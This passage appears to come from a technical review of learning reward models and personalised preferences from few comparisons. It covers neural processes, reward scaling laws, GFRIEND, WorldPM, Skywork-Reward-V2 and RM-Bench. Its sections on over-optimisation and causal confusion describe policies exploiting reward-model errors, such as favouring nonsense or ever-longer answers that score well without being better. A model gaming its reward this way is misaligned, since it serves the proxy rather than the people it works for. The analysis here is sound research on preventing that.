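Language models are also unreliable judges of personalised answers. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained reward models had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and recent large language models used as judges did similarly. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, so even a perfect judge could not have reached a correlation of 1. Still, a high win rate with GPT-4o as the judge is weak evidence of what real users would choose. Larger human tests are feasible, since *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment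 with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested a different method with 960 participants. It also included randomly selected answers as a control, which FSPO's study did not.

### Turning comparisons into a vector

FSPO keeps the examples as text. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, instead compress them into a list of numbers, z, that represents the person. They use a *neural process*, a kind of meta-learning model that turns any number of observations into predictions about new cases. One network, the encoder, processes each comparison separately. The program averages the results, and a second network converts the average into z:

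z = h₂(average of h₁(preferred, rejected) over all comparisons)

reward = g(answer, z)

Here h₁, h₂ and g are networks, and the rewards enter the Bradley–Terry model as usual. Because of the averaging, the order of the comparisons doesn't matter and their number can vary. As in FSPO, training repeatedly picks a person, uses some of their comparisons as examples and lowers the loss on other comparisons from the same person. Computing z for a new person then takes one pass through the encoder.

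A language model can use z too. In the version called NP-DPO, another network converts z into a scale and a shift for each attention block, the part of a language model that combines information from different words:

new output = scale(z) × old output + shift(z)

The same language model can then write differently for each person without a separate copy of its weights.

In a full neural process, the comparisons determine a probability distribution over z instead of a single value, and the model averages its predictions over that distribution. Kobalczyk and colleagues describe this version but present a simpler one with a single z. A single z is not enough to choose questions by OPRL's information gain, which can only be calculated from several plausible predictions. With a single z, a prediction of 50% could mean either that the model has little information about the person or that the person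 is indifferent.

### Accuracy with zero to ten examples

The clearest results on how accuracy changes with the number of examples come from a toy problem with two kinds of simulated people, who agree on half of all pairs. Without examples, the best possible accuracy is therefore 75%. A single comparison on which the two kinds disagree shows which kind a person is, so an ideal learner with n random comparisons would reach 100 − 25 × 0.5ⁿ percent. The last column of the table gives this limit.

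| Examples | Neural process | Ideal learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 100.0% |

The neural process needed three comparisons to do slightly better than an ideal learner could with one, and ten to do slightly better than an ideal learner could with three. It learned to tell the two kinds of people apart, but used the comparisons inefficiently even on this simple problem.

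Kobalczyk and colleagues also tested the method on real prompts and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. Half of the simulated people always preferred the more helpful answer and half the more honest one, according to existing scores. The researchers kept only pairs on which the groups disagreed, so a shared reward model was right 50% of the time. With ten examples, the neural process nearly matched separate reward models trained for each group. It did so again when a third group preferred the more truthful answer. NP-DPO, trained with up to six examples, also became more accurate as the number of examples grew. These tests measured how well the language model's probabilities predicted choices and didn't assess the text it wrote.

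Selecting only pairs that divide the groups makes the task much easier than it would be in practice, because a helpful answer is often honest too. If the two scores have correlation ρ, the chance of misidentifying a person after one comparison is at least

1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

At ρ = −1, the groups disagree about every pair and the error is 0. The error is 25% at ρ = 0 and about 37% at ρ = 0.7, where the groups disagree about only a quarter of pairs. More comparisons reduce the error, but slowly if they are chosen at random. At ρ = 0.7, the error is still about 16% after four comparisons and 5% after eight, even if there are only two groups and nobody makes mistakes. The neural process also learned to distinguish the groups significantly less well when they disagreed about only half of the training pairs than when they disagreed about three quarters or all of them.

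## Experiments on how far few comparisons generalise

Kobalczyk and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicts a person's choices after zero to ten comparisons. Training a policy is a harder test of the reward model, because training favours whatever the model scores highest, even where the score is wrong. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures how much a policy can gain from reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

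### Over-optimisation

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-N*, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores above every good answer. Best-of-10 has a 1% chance of picking nonsense, while best-of-8,192 has a 99.97% chance. As N grows, the learned reward keeps rising, but the true quality rises at first and then falls, a decline known as over-optimisation.

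Aouad and colleagues build on a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, which is how far the new policy's answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-N this is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.6 for four answers and 8.0 for 8,192. The true reward first rose with the square root of the divergence and then declined. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the number of comparisons affects this curve.

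The 2026 paper derives one from a simple theoretical model, in which the true reward of every possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M answers, and only a share p of them is relevant to a new prompt. The labels reveal nothing about any other answer, so a policy can at best pick the best of about 2pM answers. The best of n normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. A separate argument limits the gain to σ√(2K) for a policy with divergence K. Together they give

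average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Optimising harder raises this limit only until K reaches the logarithm. After that, only more labels can raise it. With 600 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 2.6, which best-of-N reaches at about N = 34. Aouad and colleagues construct a method whose gain is within a constant factor of the limit, even with noisy labels.

The formula explains why the gain levels off but not why it later falls, because it describes a learner that makes the best possible use of the labels. Such a learner would not mistake a nonsensical answer for a good one.

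### The fitted law

In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters played the part of the true judge. For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model wrote 600 answers, which the researchers divided into 300 pairs for the judge to label. Reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters then learned from these labels. Aouad and colleagues tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached at any N. This peak closely followed

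peak gain = a + b × √(ln M)

where a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest reward model, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training-set sizes. Growth in proportion to √M explained 80.3%, and growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-N with a reweighting of the answers that approximates reinforcement learning.

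The evidence is strong for a logarithm but weaker for the square root. A fit with ln M instead of √(ln M) explained 99.0% of the variation, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger reward models when the labels had no noise. When noise changed a third of the labels, the law explained 95% to 96% of the variation, and ln M fitted marginally better for the smallest model.

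The good fit also doesn't confirm the theory behind it. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset. All the test prompts and answers were new, so the theory, taken literally, predicts no gain. The reward models must have learned features common to good answers across prompts, and the theory represents this only through the share p.

### What the law predicts for small budgets

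The law implies that the first labels help far more than later ones, whatever the values of a and b. The table breaks down the improvement from the smallest label budget to the largest.

| Comparisons | Share of the improvement from 600 to 300,000 |
|---|---|
| 600 to 6,000 | 41% |
| 6,000 to 60,000 | 36% |
| 60,000 to 300,000 | 23% |

Doubling the budget from 600 to 1,200 labels gives 13% of the improvement, but adding 600 labels to 300,000 gives only 0.03%. If the law also held below the tested range, going from 10 comparisons to 600 would add about as much as going from 600 to 300,000.

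That extrapolation is risky. The theory's upper limit applies to any number of comparisons, but the guarantee that some method comes close to it requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. If a tenth of the compared answers are relevant to a new prompt, this means at least 800 comparisons. The upper limit also depends heavily on this share when there are few comparisons. With ten comparisons, it is 2.5σ if every compared answer is relevant and 0.6σ if 1% are. With 300,000, the two limits are 5.2σ and 4.2σ.

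Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest budget of 600 comparisons covered only two prompts. Spreading those comparisons over 600 prompts might teach a reward model much more, but the law doesn't predict how much.

It also gives the gain at the best N, which the researchers found using the true judge. Someone with 600 human labels and no such judge would have to guess when to stop optimising. The experiment used no human labels and did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, which Aouad and colleagues list as future work.

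### A shared instruction that did not transfer

When one person supplies few labels, data from other people can help only if it teaches the system how to adapt. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, tested whether a written instruction can carry that knowledge. Their method, MUSE, keeps all the weights of a 30-billion-parameter language model frozen. It learns only one piece of text, which tells the model how to turn a person's past choices into a short description of that person:

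1. The program starts with a hand-written instruction and applies it to several of 40 training users.
2. The model uses the resulting descriptions to predict other choices by the same users.
3. The model sees where its predictions failed and rewrites the instruction.
4. After repeating this process, the program keeps the version that did best on 30 other users.

It then tested the final instruction on 200 new users. One task was to predict which of 15 categories a user would assign to a news article, and the other was to predict a user's rating of a product from 1 to 5. The labels were categories and ratings rather than comparisons, with up to 24 per person. In the table, a lower rating error is better.

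| Information about the user | Correct categories | Average rating error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Description of a random other user | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Description, hand-written instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Description, learned instruction | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| Description, instruction learned from mismatched users | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| The 20 most relevant past choices | 79.0% | 0.250 |

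The learned instruction did slightly worse than the hand-written one it started from, though the difference could easily be due to chance. It also did not significantly beat an instruction learned from mismatched data, where the program described one user and tested the description on another's choices. Putting past choices in the prompt predicted ratings much better, probably because a short description loses details such as how generously someone rates.

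Byrne and colleagues attribute the failure to *meta-objective collapse*. For the 30 users used to select the instruction, 83.3% of categories were correct with descriptions from the right person's history and 80.0% with descriptions from someone else's. They conclude that the score guiding the search could not distinguish real adaptation from a well-worded general instruction, so it did not steer the search towards better ways of adapting.

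The evidence does not establish this explanation. The check used two predictions for each of the 30 users, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.0 to +11.7 points. On the 200 test users, predictions were 74.5% correct with a standard description based on the user's own history, eight points higher than with a description of a random other user. Using the user's own history evidently matters, and 30 users may have been too few to show it.

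The main result is better supported, but it does not rule out a small benefit. On the news task, the confidence interval includes an advantage of up to 4.5 points for the learned instruction over the hand-written one. Meta Reward Modeling beat a shared reward model by only about one point, so this experiment could have missed a gain of that size.

The finding covers one language model, two prediction tasks and one way of searching for instructions. It is only weak evidence about methods that learn weights across people, such as Meta Reward Modeling and FSPO. The comparison with mismatched users would also be useful for testing those methods, and FSPO's human study did not include one.

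### Competitive scores from 3,000 comparisons (GFRIEND)

Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, try to get more out of each label. Their reward model is a language model with 8 billion parameters that reasons about two answers in writing before it chooses one:

1. The model first trains on examples of step-by-step reasoning.
2. For each labelled pair, it writes several judgements without seeing the label.
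3. The program uses the label to sort these judgements into right and wrong, and then into strong and weak according to how predictable the model found its own text.
4. It pairs every right judgement with every wrong one and trains the model to prefer the right one.

If two of five judgements are right and three are wrong, one label produces six training pairs. LEASE's pseudo-labels could repeat a reward model's mistakes, but here a real label determines which judgements are right. A label produces no pairs if the judgements are all right or all wrong, so the method learns only from comparisons on which the model's judgements differ.

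The training loss is a weighted version of DPO. A judgement's level is 2 if it is strong and right, 1 if weak and right, −1 if weak and wrong, and −2 if strong and wrong. Each pair of judgements has a weight of ln(1 + exp(α × gap)), where the gap is the difference between their levels. With α = 1, a strong right judgement paired with a strong wrong one has a weight of 4.0, while a weak right judgement paired with a weak wrong one has a weight of 2.1. The loss therefore puts the most weight on separating confident correct reasoning from confident mistakes.

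With 3,000 selected comparisons, GFRIEND scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4o. An ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons scored 61.2%. On medical questions, GFRIEND scored 83% and the ordinary model 68%.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the ordinary reward model was remarkably poor. On two other tests it predicted only 46.7% and 44.2% of the preferences, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The ablations are also odd, because leaving out either the sampled reasoning or the weighted loss reduced accuracy from 83.9% to between 66% and 68%. That is slightly below the ordinary model's 68.5%, so each part apparently contributed nothing without the other.

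Zhao and colleagues selected their 3,000 comparisons from a public collection of 80,000. GFRIEND scored lower on RewardBench than an ordinary reward model of the same size trained on the whole collection, which scores 93.1%. They measured only how well their model judges pairs of answers, and did not train a policy on its judgements.

### Pretraining on 15 million forum votes (WorldPM)

Another way to need fewer labels is to learn from judgements people have already made for other reasons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, into 15 million comparisons by pairing two replies to the same question and counting the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, then fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on smaller preference datasets.

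RewardBench allows a rough comparison with GFRIEND. The last two columns of the table show a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 7,000 comparisons, without and with forum pretraining.

| Part of RewardBench | GFRIEND, 3,000 labels | Ordinary model in the GFRIEND study, 3,000 labels | WorldPM study, no pretraining, 7,000 labels | WorldPM study, pretrained, 7,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
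| Chat | 91.9 | 64.3 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Hard chat | 62.7 | 58.1 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Safety | 84.5 | 65.2 | 90.7 | 94.5 |
| Reasoning | 82.3 | 57.0 | 88.0 | 96.4 |

The fourth column shows an ordinary reward model that used no forum data, yet it scored higher than GFRIEND on every part. The comparison isn't exact, because this model had more than twice as many labels, from a carefully annotated dataset, and was built on a different language model. Its scores also include a correction for writing style that may raise them. Even so, the result suggests that a few thousand good comparisons can train an ordinary reward model far better than the GFRIEND experiments imply.

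Forum pretraining helped most when there were few labels. The next table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy with and without this pretraining. "Human preferences" are choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models. "Objective tests" is the average over eight tests, mostly of mathematics, code and knowledge, where one answer is correct.

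| Comparisons for fine-tuning | Human preferences | Objective tests |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8 → 66.7 | 69.7 → 74.9 |
| 100,000 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 72.2 → 75.5 |
| 800,000 | 68.1 → 68.9 | 78.1 → 79.0 |

With pretraining, 7,000 comparisons gave better results than 100,000 without it. But the datasets differ in quality as well as size, so this does not show that pretraining can replace 93,000 labels.

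Pretraining the reward model also improved the answers obtained from a language model. The 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 answers, which were scored on Arena Hard, a test with an AI judge. Pretraining raised the score from 65.9 to 70.3 when the reward model was fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons, and from 72.4 to 74.6 when it was fine-tuned on 800,000.

Before fine-tuning, models of every size steadily improved at spotting answers with deliberate flaws as they trained on more forum data, and the largest also improved on all the objective tests. But on subjective tests, where people or GPT-4 chose the answer they liked better, performance soon stopped improving and sometimes got worse. A reward model seems to learn a lot from fifteen million votes about which answers are correct, but additional votes do little to help it predict which of two acceptable answers a person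 will prefer.

Wang and colleagues suggest that forum voters and the test judges want different things. More forum data made the reward model favour shorter answers, whereas some judges preferred longer ones. After the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted people's choices better than the 7-billion one, but more training data still didn't help. They leave this as an open question.

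The kind of forum mattered more than its subject. A model trained on 800,000 comparisons from StackExchange as a whole predicted 62.8% of human preferences, and one trained only on its mathematics forum predicted 62.9%. A model trained on the same number of comparisons from Reddit predicted 55.1%.

### Twenty-six million curated comparisons (Skywork-Reward-V2)

An alternative is to collect so many comparisons that the reward model rarely has to score an unfamiliar case. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets, kept 26 million, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

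People checked only a small part of the data. In the first stage, which produced about a million comparisons, annotators labelled some pairs, and language models labelled others after seeing similar pairs that people had labelled. The program searched for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. It fetched eight for each mistake and fewer for each correct prediction, down to one when the model gave the right answer a 90% chance. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining data without human help.

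The main model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% on seven tests, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Training on about 290,000 of the 16 million pairs in an early version of the dataset was enough to beat the earlier model.

More data alone did not produce this improvement. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs, the reward model did no better than the one they had started with. In a smaller test, human filtering added 2.3 points, while filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1.

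How people labelled also made a large difference. The average score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 points when they followed a strict procedure and could use search engines and other language models. Someone who can afford only a few hundred labels may therefore gain more from checking each one carefully than from collecting more. But this applies mainly to questions with better and worse answers, because an annotator can't use a search engine to find out which style another person likes.

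These 26 million comparisons also reflect the preferences of people in general. When Cai and colleagues moved Meta Reward Modeling to a newer version of Skywork-Reward, accuracy for new people rose by less than a point. Liu and colleagues warn against relying on a single test. Among 31 open reward models, raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve results on other tests, and earlier studies found that reward models with higher scores can work worse in use.

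### Causal confusion

A reward model can predict comparisons well by relying on a feature that usually accompanies good behaviour but does not make it good. This is called *causal confusion*. Researchers had reported such failures anecdotally before Tien and colleagues studied them systematically in simulated robots, including an arm that spun instead of reaching its target.

The same can happen with language models. Suppose the longer of two answers is better in 80% of pairs. A reward model that only measures length is then right 80% of the time, even on held-out pairs, but a policy trained on it will write longer and longer answers without improving them. Causal confusion is thus one source of the reward model errors that a policy exploits during over-optimisation.

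Such a shortcut is harder to rule out with few labels. In this example, five random comparisons have a 33% chance of containing no counterexample, and ten have an 11% chance. If one or two do appear, they may look like careless answers.

*WorldPM* shows the same shortcut in language reward models, and how more data weakens it. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs in which people preferred the longer reply but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one, so its predictions followed length more closely than people's choices did. As training continued, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When Wang and colleagues used the model to pick the best of 256 answers, the answers it picked also became shorter as training went on.

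RM-Bench, a test that Liu and colleagues used, measures this weakness directly. The more impressive style belongs to the better answer in the test's easy pairs and to the worse answer in its hard pairs.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27 billion parameters | 94.3 | 88.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 95.1 | 92.1 | 54.0 |
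| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 90.3 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 96.4 | 97.0 | 86.5 |

The first model scored 94.3% on RewardBench but was less accurate than chance when style and substance conflicted. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model largely avoided this problem, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model did not, although it was trained on the same 26 million comparisons. Good data was therefore not enough for a small model.

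RM-Bench tests the reward model but not a policy trained on it, so it can't show how much a policy would exploit the shortcut. It also can detect only shortcuts its designers thought of. Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, but they note that emotional and cultural preferences are much harder to isolate.
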